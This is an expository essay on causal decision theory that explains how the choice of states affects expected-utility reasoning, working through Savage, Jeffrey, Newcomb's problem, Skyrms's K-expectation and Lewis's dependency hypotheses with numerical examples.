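# Causal decision theory and the choice of states when actions are predicted

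## Why the choice of states matters

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when she is unsure what they will lead to. The usual method is to list the ways the world might be, work out how good each act's outcome would be in each, and average the results, giving more weight to the likelier possibilities. Causal decision theory is a family of versions of this method that philosophers have developed since the 1970s. In all of them, an act's value depends on what it would bring about, not on whether it is evidence of something good.

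To apply causal decision theory, an agent must first divide the possibilities into a list of states, which she can do in many ways. Often the choice of list makes no difference. But when her act is correlated with something it does not influence, such as an earlier prediction of it, the choice of list can change which act the theory favours.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He defined a state of the world as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. A consequence, or outcome, is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a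 saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The states are "good" and "rotten". If the egg is rotten and goes straight into the bowl, the outcome is no omelet and five wasted eggs.

The states must form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true in every possible world. Each member of the set is a cell. The agent has a credence in each cell, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, written P(S). She also assigns a utility to each outcome, a number for how much she values it. Savage's formula multiplies the two and adds up over the states:

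EU(A) = Σ P(S) × V(A and S)

Here V(A and S) is the value of doing A in state S. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum uses the example of an umbrella. Taking it has a value of 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home has a value of −10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, taking it has an overall value of −0.7 and leaving it has an overall value of −3, so the agent should take it.

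Savage knew that whoever sets up a decision problem chooses its states. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet can split each of the two states, good egg and rotten egg, in two. Making every such distinction would mean planning one's entire life in a single decision. Savage thought this absurd, so people in practice reason about "small worlds" that ignore most distinctions. He wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and suspected that the selection depended on judgment and experience.

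### When dominance reasoning fails

Some choices seem to need no credences. Savage describes a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win. The businessman concludes that he should buy. An act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state, and the principle of dominance is that an agent should prefer the dominating act. Savage's formula guarantees this because it gives both acts the same weights P(S). If A has a better outcome than B in every state, A's average must be higher, whatever the weights are.

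The same reasoning can justify absurd choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, and so decides not to study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns such a case utilities of 1 for passing after studying, 5 for passing without studying, −8 for failing after studying and −2 for failing without studying. Not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if he fails. It therefore has the higher expected utility whatever his credence in passing, as long as the same credence is used for both acts. But using the same credence for both ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely.

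Savage's own remedy, as Titelbaum explains, was to require that the states be independent of the acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worried that agents might not always be able to find such states, and in 1965 he published a theory that does without them. He also wanted to do without causal notions, as Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, points out. Jeffrey's change was to weight each state by the agent's credence in it conditional on the act, P(S/A):

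V(A) = Σ P(S/A) × V(A and S)

Suppose the student's credence in passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.2 if he doesn't. Studying then has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has a value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study after all.

V(A) is often called the news value of A, because it measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. It also applies to propositions the agent cannot control. Titelbaum's example is a fan who wonders whether it would be good news that an injured player will play tonight. Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest news value.

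### Why Jeffrey's formula works for any partition

Jeffrey's formula has a second advantage, which has nothing to do with students and exams. It gives an act the same value whichever partition the agent uses. To see why, start with the finest division there is, into single possible worlds W. The news value of A is then

V(A) = Σ P(W/A) × V(W).

We can sort the worlds into the cells of a partition. For a world W in cell S, the probability calculus gives P(W/A) = P(S/A) × P(W/A and S). If we substitute this into the sum and group the worlds by cell, the terms P(W/A and S) × V(W) within each cell add up to V(A and S), so the whole sum becomes Σ P(S/A) × V(A and S). This is Jeffrey's formula again, and the derivation works for any partition. Gallow states the same result for any partition and any proposition in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.

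With Savage's weights, the derivation fails at the second step. A world in cell S gets the weight P(S) × P(W/A and S), which equals P(W/A) only if P(S) = P(S/A), meaning that the act is no evidence about the cell. Savage's formula and Jeffrey's agree if every cell meets this condition. Otherwise, Savage's average can change with the partition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an extreme case from the philosopher David Lewis, in which each cell contains only worlds that the agent values equally. Within each cell, V(A and S) is then the same for every act, so Savage's formula gives all acts the same value, including studying and not studying.

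How one divides up the states can make a difference in Savage's theory, although *Causal Decision Theory and Conditioning* (2016), a sceptical blog primer, holds that it does not. It makes no difference if the agent starts with states that are independent of her acts and merely merges some of them, because the merged states are independent as well.

Joyce (2000) argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that any theory of rational choice needs partition invariance, his name for a property that Jeffrey's formula has. He holds that Savage's equation is sure to give correct values only in "grand world" problems, where the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. People never face decisions in that form. They work with a handful of coarse states, so a theory for them has to give the right answer on those states too.

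### Newcomb's problem

Although Jeffrey's formula handles the exam and needs no special partition, the matter is still open because of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) gives a version with numbers. An open box holds 1,000 dollars, and a closed box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already guessed which she will do, and put the million in the closed box if and only if the guess was that she would take that box alone.

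"Right 90% of the time" is usually read to mean that the agent's credence in a correct prediction is 0.9 given either act. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the observation that the share of one-boxing predictions that come true does not determine this credence. Suppose that 90% of predictions of each kind come true but the predictor foresees one-boxing only a tenth of the time. Then half of those who take one box find it empty. The calculations below use the standard reading and assume that utility is proportional to money.

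Jeffrey's values are

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

so one box is far ahead. Now go back to unconditional weights and try two ways of dividing the world, one by what is in the closed box and one by whether the prediction is right.

| | Box full | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
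| Take two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Suppose first that the states are the possible contents of the box, and let p be the agent's credence that it is full. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × p, and taking two is worth 1,000,000 × p + 1,000. Taking two boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more whatever p is, because it dominates taking one. If the states are instead "right" and "wrong", with credences 0.9 and 0.1, neither act dominates. Taking one box is then worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking two is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000. So the same formula and the same beliefs give two boxes the higher value on one partition and one box the higher value on the other. A participant in the forum thread *Decision theory and partition dependence* had struggled to think of a case like this, where the choice of partition changes the act and not just the number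 attached to it.

Neither partition can be formed by merging cells of the other. "The prediction is right" means that the agent takes only the closed box and it is full, or takes both boxes and the closed one is empty, so this state is defined partly by the agent's act.

### Two kinds of independence

Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts does not settle which of the two partitions to use, because each meets it in one sense and fails it in another. "Right" and "wrong" are probabilistically independent of the act, since the credence in "right" is 0.9 either way, so Savage's weights and Jeffrey's give identical values with this partition. But they depend causally on the act. With the million already in the box, taking both boxes makes the prediction wrong, and taking one makes it right. "Full" and "empty" are causally independent of the act, since nothing the agent does now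 changes the contents, but her act is strong evidence about them. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, evidential and causal decision theorists can share Savage's formula and differ only over which kind of independence the states must have.

Readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle took the evidential side. Many of them objected that the dominance argument assumes states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that the presence of the million is not independent of them. In addition, people who take one box average 900,000, compared with about 100,000 for people who take two.

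Nozick replies with a case, which Schmidtz and Wright retell, about a man called Joe. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's genes also included a tendency towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but choosing an academic career would be evidence that Stu is his father and that he will get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to take up athletics for that reason, since his choice of career can't change who his father is. If so, a probabilistic link between act and state is no reason to act unless the act influences the state. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an argument about a friend who can see into the closed box and wants the agent to get as much as possible. Whatever the friend sees, she will advise taking both boxes. Causal decision theorists answer that one-boxers end up richer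 because the predictor offered them a better pair of options, just as business-class passengers are richer than others but didn't become so by flying business class.

These replies make a good case that "right" and "wrong" are the wrong states for Newcomb's problem, but they don't yet give a rule for finding the right ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that dominance settles a problem if it applies to any accurate representation of it, but the student's table of passing and failing was accurate too. The states must meet some further condition, and "the act has no influence on them" is hard to apply when the agent is unsure what her act influences. Schmidtz and Wright consider a smoker who does not know whether smoking causes cancer or whether a gene causes both. If her states are "I will get cancer" and "I won't", smoking seems to dominate, but she can't tell whether those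 states are independent of her act. They suggest using "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer" instead. Her choice has no effect on which of these is true, and smoking no longer dominates.

Causal decision theorists have responded in two ways. Some specify a privileged partition, such as Brian Skyrms's division by the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence. Others, including Howard Sobel and Joyce, look for a causal formula that works on every partition, as Jeffrey's does. A commenter in the forum thread doubted that the second approach gains much, arguing that the causal conditionals in such formulas implicitly bring in a choice of partition. The blog primer calls the existing proposals "vague or ad hoc or infeasible".

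When someone has predicted an agent's act, the probabilities she assigns to the states can change as she makes up her mind. Let q be her credence that she will take one box. If the predictor is 90% accurate, her credence that the closed box is full is p = 0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8 × q. This doesn't affect which act is better in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes has an expected payoff 1,000 higher than taking one at every value of p. It would matter in a problem where the better act depends on p. This raises the question of what makes a partition the right one for evaluating an act, and whether a right one exists at all for an agent whose acts have been predicted.

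## Skyrms's K-expectation

Brian Skyrms proposed an early rule for choosing the states, first in his book *Causal Necessity* (1980) and then in "Causal Decision Theory" (1982). He separated the things that affect how a decision turns out into those the agent can influence and those she can't. Under his rule, when she evaluates an act, she should treat it as affecting only the things she can influence and keep her present credences about everything else.

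### The formula

A K-partition divides the possibilities by the things the agent can't influence. Each cell K is one full description of how those things might be. The agent also needs a partition of consequences, C, covering the things she may influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the descriptions in this second list, unlike the cells, don't have to be full. The value of an act is then its K-expectation:

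U(A) = Σⱼ P(Kⱼ) × Σᵢ P(Cᵢ/A and Kⱼ) × V(A and Cᵢ and Kⱼ)

To calculate an act's K-expectation, the agent starts with an average for each cell. She averages the values of the act's possible consequences, weighting each consequence by her credence in it conditional on both the act and the cell. She then averages the results across cells, weighting each by her unconditional credence in its cell. Skyrms held that she should choose an act with the highest K-expectation.

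Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, reaches this formula by changing one term in Jeffrey's. An agent can work out an act's news value in two steps as well:

V(A) = Σⱼ P(Kⱼ/A) × Σᵢ P(Cᵢ/A and Kⱼ) × V(A and Cᵢ and Kⱼ)

Jeffrey's formula differs from Skyrms's only in weighting each cell by P(K/A) instead of P(K). As with Savage's formula, the two values agree when the act gives no evidence about the cells, so Armendt can call Jeffrey's theory "usually a very good theory" while rejecting it.

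The inner average is Jeffrey's formula applied within a cell, so it equals V(A and K) whichever list of consequences the agent uses, however coarse. She still has to choose the cells correctly.

### What belongs in a cell

*Causal Necessity*, which Gallow quotes, defines a cell as a maximally specific description of "the factors outside our influence at the time of decision" that are causally relevant to the outcomes of our acts. Each part of the definition excludes some partitions that would give wrong answers or create needless work.

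An act can cause an outcome without having any influence over whether it happens. Gallow illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Someone wants a window to break, and another person's rock is already flying towards it. If she throws her own rock, it will deflect the other one and break the window; otherwise the other rock will break it. Her throw would cause the breakage, but she has no influence over whether the window breaks, so the breakage belongs in the cells. Only the effort of throwing varies with her act, so K-expectation favours doing nothing. Skyrms's 1982 article opens by recommending that we judge acts by their "causal consequences", which might seem to count the breakage in favour of throwing. Gallow treats this as a slip, since Skyrms and the other early causal theorists wrote far more often of influence and control.

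The phrase "at the time of decision" is there because people lose influence over things as time passes. A smoker could decide yesterday whether to smoke that day, but today she can't change what she did. In his later paper on ratifiability, Skyrms observes that in a series of decisions the same choice can be a consequence at first, then an act, and finally part of the state of the world. An agent facing such a series needs a new K-partition each time she decides. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction belongs in the cells of the partition only because the predictor has already made it.

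The description stays short because it includes only causally relevant factors. For example, a smoker worried about cancer can leave out the colour of her lighter. Armendt adds that the factors should be relevant to outcomes the agent cares about, which shortens the description further.

Maximal specificity is the least obvious requirement, and an extreme case helps show why Skyrms needed it. Suppose a smoker thinks that a certain gene causes cancer, and she uses a single cell, "I have the gene or I don't". She can't influence whether that is true, but her credence in it is 1 whatever she does, so the K-expectation of each act is its news value. The inner average then includes any evidence her act gives her about the gene. A cell has to be specific enough that, once she supposes it true, her act gives her no further evidence about things she can't influence. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters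 from Long Ago*, describes the same effect in Lewis's formula, where averaging within the cells "screens off" whatever the act merely indicates. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, points out that theories that define causation by probabilities also remove spurious correlations by conditioning on a carefully chosen partition.

### The smoking gene

Armendt's main example, which he names after the statistician R. A. Fisher, is about a smoker who believes that smoking is harmless. She thinks a gene both inclines people to smoke and disposes them to cancer, which would explain why smokers get cancer more often. She would enjoy a cigarette now. Should she refrain because smoking would be a sign that she has the gene?

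Armendt gives enjoying the cigarette a utility of 2 and getting cancer a utility of −1,000. The smoker's credence that she will get cancer is 0.74 if she smokes and 0.26 if she refrains. Her credence that she will enjoy the cigarette is 0.95 if she smokes and, by Armendt's figures, still 0.05 if she refrains. The news values are therefore

V(smoke) = 0.74 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 2 = −738.1

V(refrain) = 0.26 × (−1,000) + 0.05 × 2 = −259.9

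and evidential decision theory, at least in its simple form, tells her to refrain.

The cells for the K-expectation are "I have the gene" and "I don't". Whether or not she smokes, her credence in cancer is 0.845 given the gene and 0.155 without it. Her credences about enjoying the cigarette are the same as before.

| | Gene | No gene | News value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −843.1 | −153.1 | −738.1 |
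| Refrain | −844.9 | −154.9 | −259.9 |

Smoking is better by 1.8 in each cell, or by 2 in Armendt's rounded figures. The 1.8 is the 2 units of pleasure multiplied by 0.9, the amount by which smoking raises her chance of enjoying the cigarette. Smoking therefore dominates refraining and has the higher K-expectation whatever her credence in the gene. If that credence is 0.5, for instance, the K-expectation is −498.1 for smoking and −499.9 for refraining.

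Refraining nevertheless has the higher news value, by 478, entirely because of the weights. Armendt's figures imply that her credence in having the gene is about 0.85 if she smokes and 0.15 if she refrains. Having the gene is worse than not having it by 690, so a shift of 0.7 in credence far outweighs the pleasure of a cigarette. But refraining would not remove the gene, any more than taking up athletics would change who Joe's father is, and Armendt thinks refraining would be a mistake.

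### When the agent is unsure what causes what

The smoker in that example didn't need the averaging, since dominance reasoning gives the same answer. The weights start to matter when she doubts that smoking is harmless.

Skyrms's solution, as Armendt summarises it, puts the rival causal hypotheses into the cells. For each hypothesis, the agent lists the factors that would be relevant if it were true. Each cell of the larger partition then joins a hypothesis to one possible combination of its factors. This is still a K-partition because nothing the agent does now affects which hypothesis is true. Armendt says the partition can include any hypothesis the agent takes seriously, even one on which aliens are running cancer experiments on smokers from afar.

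Suppose that the smoker has some credence h that smoking causes cancer, and otherwise accepts the gene story. She now has three cells: the gene story is true and she has the gene, the gene story is true and she doesn't, or smoking causes cancer. In the first two, smoking is still better by 1.8. In the third, suppose that this cigarette would raise her chance of cancer by one percentage point. That costs 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, so smoking is worse by 8.2. Its overall advantage is

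(1 − h) × 1.8 − h × 8.2 = 1.8 − 10h

and she should refrain if h is more than 0.18. She can act sensibly without settling what causes cancer. The weights are still unconditional, so it doesn't matter whether she regards her smoking as evidence for one hypothesis or the other.

The smoker in the previous section used a simple version of this method when she took "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer" as her states. An agent who knows what causes what but not how strongly can also use it, with a separate cell for each strength she considers possible. The drawback is that the number of cells grows quickly, since three hypotheses with four yes-or-no factors each already make 48.

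### Cells and chances

Skyrms connected his cells to objective chance, which is probability that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. According to Gallow, Skyrms assumed that a cell and an act together fix the chances of the possible outcomes. Lewis's "principal principle" requires an agent who knows the chance of something to have a credence equal to that chance. If she follows this principle, the term P(C/A and K) in the formula equals the chance that C would have if she did A in cell K. The inner average then weights outcomes by their chances, and the outer average accounts for her uncertainty about which chances she faces.

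Armendt separates the two with a coin that is biased either 2 to 1 towards heads or 2 to 1 towards tails. If the agent thinks the two biases equally likely, her credence in heads if she tosses the coin is 1/2. Yet she is certain that the chance of heads is either 2/3 or 1/3, not 1/2. Mixing the possibilities is harmless here, since deciding to toss the coin is no evidence about its bias. The smoker's credence of 0.74 in cancer is also a mixture, of 0.845 and 0.155, but its proportions change with the act, even though the two chances stay the same.

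The link to chance also relaxes the demand for maximal specificity, which nobody could meet literally. "I have the gene", for instance, doesn't describe everything relevant to cancer. Gallow proves that splitting cells further doesn't change any act's value, as long as the old and new cells both fix the chances and the agent's credences match those chances. The agent can therefore stop adding detail once her cells fix the chances of the outcomes she cares about. The proof doesn't cover agents who think they can foresee how a chance process will come out. Rabinowicz describes an agent who knows that an outcome has a chance of one half but has a hunch that it will happen. Lewis had no firm view about such cases and considered them harder for decision theory than Newcomb's problem.

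By using chances, Skyrms also avoided relying on counterfactuals, the conditionals about what would happen if an agent did something. Other early causal theorists, including Allan Gibbard and William Harper, weighted each outcome by the agent's credence that it would result if she did the act. Skyrms thought such conditionals too ambiguous to leave unanalysed. For example, "If I refrained, I wouldn't have the gene" sounds true if the smoker reasons back from refraining to its likely cause, but false if she holds her genes fixed.

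Chancy acts raise another difficulty. Gallow's example is a bet that costs 100 dollars and pays back 1 dollar if a coin lands heads. There may be no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. If so, "I would lose 99 dollars" and "I would lose 100 dollars" are both untrue, her credence in each is 0, and the terrible bet gets a value of 0, the same as declining it. With K-expectation and a fair coin, its value is −99.50. Skyrms still kept a role for counterfactuals. He proposed that an agent's credence in "if I did A, C would happen" should equal the chance she expects C to have, given A and the factors outside her influence. He was willing to accept Gibbard and Harper's formula too if its conditionals were read this way.

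### Objections to the choice of cells

Eells (1982) defended the traditional theory against Skyrms and Lewis, and Armendt reports two of his objections to K-expectation. The first is that the theory is only as good as the agent's K-partition, and she has no general method for finding one. To find it, she must understand what it means for a state to be outside her influence, and what it means for a state to be causally relevant to an act's having a certain outcome. Eells thought that a useful decision theory, even one that describes ideal reasoning, should not require such a subtle grasp of causation. The second objection is that the theory lacked a representation theorem, a proof that any preferences obeying certain axioms fit the theory's formula for some credences and utilities. Jeffrey's theory had one, which Eells took as a guarantee that Jeffrey's theory applies broadly.

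The complaint about subtlety also applies in part to Jeffrey's theory. To apply that theory, an agent must identify the propositions she can make true at will, and Skyrms argued in his later paper that this already takes causal judgment. But it takes much less than finding a K-partition does. A smoker can easily tell that lighting a cigarette is up to her, but she may have little idea what else affects her chance of cancer. She does not have to be right about these other factors, since, as Armendt stresses, a K-partition has to fit only the agent's own beliefs, and the method for rival hypotheses allows for her doubts.

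She does need the concept of influence itself. Skyrms left the analysis of influence open and expected causal decision theorists to disagree about it. In *Causal probability*, Pollock (2002) tried to avoid relying on the concept. His definition of causal probability is related to Skyrms's but uses objective probabilities and does not take causal dependence as basic. Armendt answers Eells by proving a representation theorem for K-expectation and using the agent's own preferences to pick out suitable cells.

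Lewis objected instead to Skyrms's wording. Armendt reports that Lewis accepted the description of the cells only on a broad reading, which makes them equivalent to his own dependency hypotheses. The choice of reading matters for the smoker who is unsure what causes cancer. A gene is plainly a "factor outside our influence", but it is less clear that "smoking causes cancer" counts as one, because it is a claim about how outcomes depend on acts. If it doesn't count, her cells don't specify whether smoking causes cancer, which is what she is unsure about.

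## Lewis's dependency hypotheses

In his 1981 version of causal decision theory, David Lewis called the cells dependency hypotheses. Each is a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. Since his cells consist entirely of claims about such dependence, "smoking causes cancer" clearly can belong in one. Lewis arrived at dependency hypotheses by generalising an earlier, simpler proposal.

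### Weighting outcomes by conditionals

In a letter to Lewis in 1972, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional credences in Jeffrey's formula with credences in conditionals. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea. They started from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she did it. If A □→ O stands for "if the agent did A, outcome O would result", the value of an act is

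U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The smoker who thinks that a gene causes both smoking and cancer illustrates the difference from Jeffrey's formula. Her credence in cancer is 0.74 given that she smokes and 0.26 given that she refrains. But if she has a credence of 0.5 in having the gene, and her credence in a conditional equals the chance she expects its outcome to have, then her credence that she would get cancer if she smoked is 0.5 × 0.845 + 0.5 × 0.155 = 0.5. Her credence that she would get it if she refrained is also 0.5, so cancer no longer counts against smoking.

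Stalnaker also proposed that such a conditional is true if and only if O is true in the nearest possible world where the agent does A, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. If there is always a single nearest world, exactly one outcome would result from each act.

On that assumption, we can describe any world by a list of conditionals, one for each act, giving the outcome that the act would have. In each world, some such list is true. Two different lists can't both be true, because they disagree about the outcome of at least one act. The lists therefore form a partition, and each one is a dependency hypothesis.

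### The four cells of Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has two acts, and the closed box can be either full or empty, so there are four lists.

| Cell | If she took one box | If she took two boxes | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full whatever she does | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | p |
| Empty whatever she does | 0 | 1,000 | 1 − p |
| Full only if she takes one | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Full only if she takes both | 0 | 1,001,000 | 0 |

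The zeros come from Gibbard and Harper's condition for causal independence. As Dorst (2013) explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold given one act exactly when it would hold given the other. Gibbard and Harper thought the contents of the box clearly meet this condition, because the money is either there or not before the agent chooses. That leaves only the top two cells, and taking both boxes is better by 1,000 in each.

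Lewis's formula uses the cells themselves as states:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Lewis's formula gives the same values as Gibbard and Harper's here. The credence in a conditional A □→ O is the sum of the credences of the cells whose lists include it. In each such cell K, doing A leads to O, so V(A and K) equals V(O) as long as O settles everything the agent cares about. The two sums therefore contain the same terms, grouped differently. Lewis proved this in his 1981 article, and Gallow repeats the proof.

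The recommendation depends heavily on the zeros. Let r be the agent's credence that the box is full only if she takes one, and s her credence that it is full only if she takes both. The advantage of taking both boxes is then

1,000 − 1,000,000 × (r − s)

and she should take one box if r exceeds s by more than 0.001. An agent who thinks there is one chance in 500 that her choice reaches back and fixes the prediction, and none that it does the reverse, should take one box by Lewis's own formula. There is nothing evidential about this advice, because she suspects that her choice really does influence the contents. But it shows how much a causal theorist needs to say about which conditionals are true.

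### From outcomes to chances

Lewis built his dependency hypotheses out of conditionals about chances, such as "if I tossed the coin, the chance of heads would be 1/2". He used chances because he did not believe that there is always a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, though he thought there was still a fact about the chance that it would have landed heads.

A cell is now a list that gives, for each act, the chances that the relevant states would have if the agent did it. Lewis called such a list a probabilistic full pattern. For the smoker, one list gives cancer a chance of 0.845 whether or not she smokes, which corresponds to having the gene, and another gives it 0.155 either way, which corresponds to not having it. On a third list, the chance is one percentage point higher if she smokes, which is what "smoking causes cancer" means for her decision. Gibbard and Harper's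 conditionals are the special case in which, for each act, one state would have a chance of 1.

Lewis also had to say which states these chances are chances of. He required them to form what he called a rich partition. A partition into states S is rich if

V(A and S and K) = V(A and S)

for every act, state and dependency hypothesis. In other words, once the agent knows what she did and which state obtained, learning how outcomes depended on her act would tell her nothing more that she cares about. "I have the gene" and "I don't" fail this test, because the smoker would still want to know how likely she was to get cancer. "I get cancer" and "I don't" pass it, if we also specify whether she enjoys the cigarette. The states in a rich partition are therefore closer to what Savage called consequences than to what he called states, and they play a different part from the cells K.

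The states must also be distinct from the choice itself. "The prediction is right" fails this requirement because it is partly a fact about whether the agent takes one box or two. Lewis's requirement therefore rules out the partition into right and wrong predictions, which favoured one-boxing under Savage's formula.

### What Lewis was sure of

Lewis's main thesis was that an agent should maximise expected utility calculated with dependency hypotheses, whatever those turn out to be. He held "much more tentatively" that the dependency hypotheses are exactly the lists of conditionals about chances.

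Lewis seems to have hesitated over whether those lists cover every world. If there is sometimes no fact about what an act's outcome would be, there may sometimes be no fact about its chance either. Gallow quotes Joyce's example of the chance that, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, she would become a dentist. Joyce thinks nothing in the world fixes a number for that chance. If an agent's options are like that, no list of precise chances is true, and Lewis admitted that he might then have to choose between his approach and Sobel's.

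The main thesis doesn't depend on settling the disagreements about the nature of dependency hypotheses. Lewis called these disagreements "small matters" beside the formula that causal theorists shared, and Skyrms took a similar view. Someone who analyses causation in terms of probabilities can describe the cells by causally relevant factors, and someone who analyses it in terms of chance can use conditional chances. But an agent who accepts only the main thesis still needs to know what depends on her act before she can apply it.

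### Excluding backtracking conditionals

Suppose an agent takes both boxes, finds 1,000 dollars, and knows that the predictor is never wrong. Gallow describes two ways she might think about what would have happened if she had taken one box. She might think, "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have predicted that, so I would have got a million." Or she might think, "If I had taken one box, the predictor would still have predicted that I would take both, so I would have got nothing." Each can sound true to many people.

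The thought about the missing million backtracks, because the agent reasons from the supposed act to what would have led up to it, and then forward to the money. Ordinary English allows this. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man known to be obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. It seems true that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. But he could hardly set an early alarm in order to have gone to bed earlier.

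If the agent in Newcomb's problem uses backtracking conditionals and is sure that the predictor is never wrong, she gives all her credence to the cell "full only if she takes one". Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000, as in evidential decision theory. Causal theorists therefore have to exclude backtracking. John Martin Fischer tried to avoid this by claiming that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance, but Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that the attempt fails. Fischer's approach is certainly unavailable to anyone who uses Gibbard and Harper's formula, since accepting those conditionals changes the weights.

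Dorst argues that the theory's own account of conditionals leads to backtracking. He says that an agent who trusts the predictor must think the predictor is right in nearby possible worlds too, since otherwise she could not be so confident about the actual one. If so, the predictor has foreseen one box in the nearest world where she takes one box, and two boxes in the nearest world where she takes two. The contents of the box therefore fail Gibbard and Harper's test of independence, and their formula recommends one-boxing.

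The weak point is the step from most nearby worlds to the nearest one, because a predictor can be right in almost all the worlds near ours and wrong in the nearest. Lewis's way of ranking worlds gives great weight to a shared past, so the nearest world in which a two-boxer takes one box instead has the same prediction, and the predictor is wrong there. The agent can consider that world very similar to her own and still think it very unlikely that the predictor is wrong in her own.

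Dorst gives another example, without a predictor. Let G be the proposition that a year ago I was one year away from going to the zoo. G would be true if I went to the zoo today and false if I stayed at home. By Gibbard and Harper's test, G depends causally on my choice, though it is about last year. This is a good objection to their test as they stated it. It is weaker against Lewis, because he allowed only states that are distinct from the choice, and G is partly a fact about what I do today.

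A more general complaint is that excluding backtracking counterfactuals is circular. Gallow defines a causal counterfactual as one that holds fixed everything except the act and whatever the act influences. The agent was supposed to use counterfactuals to work out what her act influences, but on this definition she must already know what it influences before she can tell which counterfactuals to use.

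This is not a problem for Skyrms, who took influence for granted and explained his conditionals in terms of it. Lewis is more vulnerable because he wanted to explain causal dependence through counterfactuals, so he needs a reason for holding the past fixed that doesn't mention causes. His ranking of worlds by similarity is meant to provide one. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that it is doubtful whether the English conditional works that way, but allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the reading they want.

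Stipulating this sense of "would" makes the formula clear, but doesn't show that anyone should follow it. A one-boxer can agree that, in this sense, the box would still be empty if she took it alone, and ask why she should base her choice on that. Causal theorists have to answer with cases such as Joe's choice of career, where reasoning back from an act to its causes seems plainly foolish. The conditionals only state the causal theorists' view of those cases, so they can't be used to argue for it.

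### When Skyrms and Lewis must agree

Acts can have the same values under Skyrms's partition as under Lewis's, even when the two partitions differ. Gallow shows why this happens in cases where one partition refines the other, meaning that each cell of the coarser partition is made up of whole cells of the finer one.

His argument needs two further conditions. Both partitions must fix the chances, so that every world in which the agent does A and K is true has the same chances. Both must also be admissible, which means that the agent's credences conditional on A and K match those chances. If ch(O) is the chance of outcome O when she does A in cell K, it follows that

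V(A and K) = Σ ch(O) × V(O)

If a smaller cell k is part of K, every world in which she does A and k is true is also a world in which she does A and K is true, so it has the same chances. Since the finer partition is admissible too, her credences conditional on A and k match those chances, so V(A and k) equals V(A and K). Each small cell inside K contributes her credence in it multiplied by this common value. These credences add up to P(K), so together the small cells contribute P(K) × V(A and K), which is what the large cell contributed. Summing over all the large cells gives the same U(A) for both partitions.

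Gallow states the conditions for the chances of all propositions, which is stricter than the argument requires. Suppose we split the cell "I have the gene" by whether the smoker's lighter is red or blue. The lighter already has its colour, so the chance that it is red is already 1 or 0, and the unsplit cell doesn't fix which. Under the strict conditions, no cell that qualifies can be split into smaller ones that also qualify. But cancer has the same chance whatever the lighter's colour. If we apply the conditions only to the chances of outcomes the agent cares about, as in the equation above, the argument covers this case and many others.

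Lewis made a similar point in a 1982 letter that Rabinowicz later published. Rabinowicz had objected that Lewis's cells specify only how the things an agent cares about depend on her acts, while Sobel's equivalent cells specify how everything does. Lewis replied that he could have used the more detailed cells throughout. The extra detail can't change the agent's credence that an act would lead to an outcome of a given value, because the original cells already cover every kind of dependence that matters to her. Rabinowicz accepted this.

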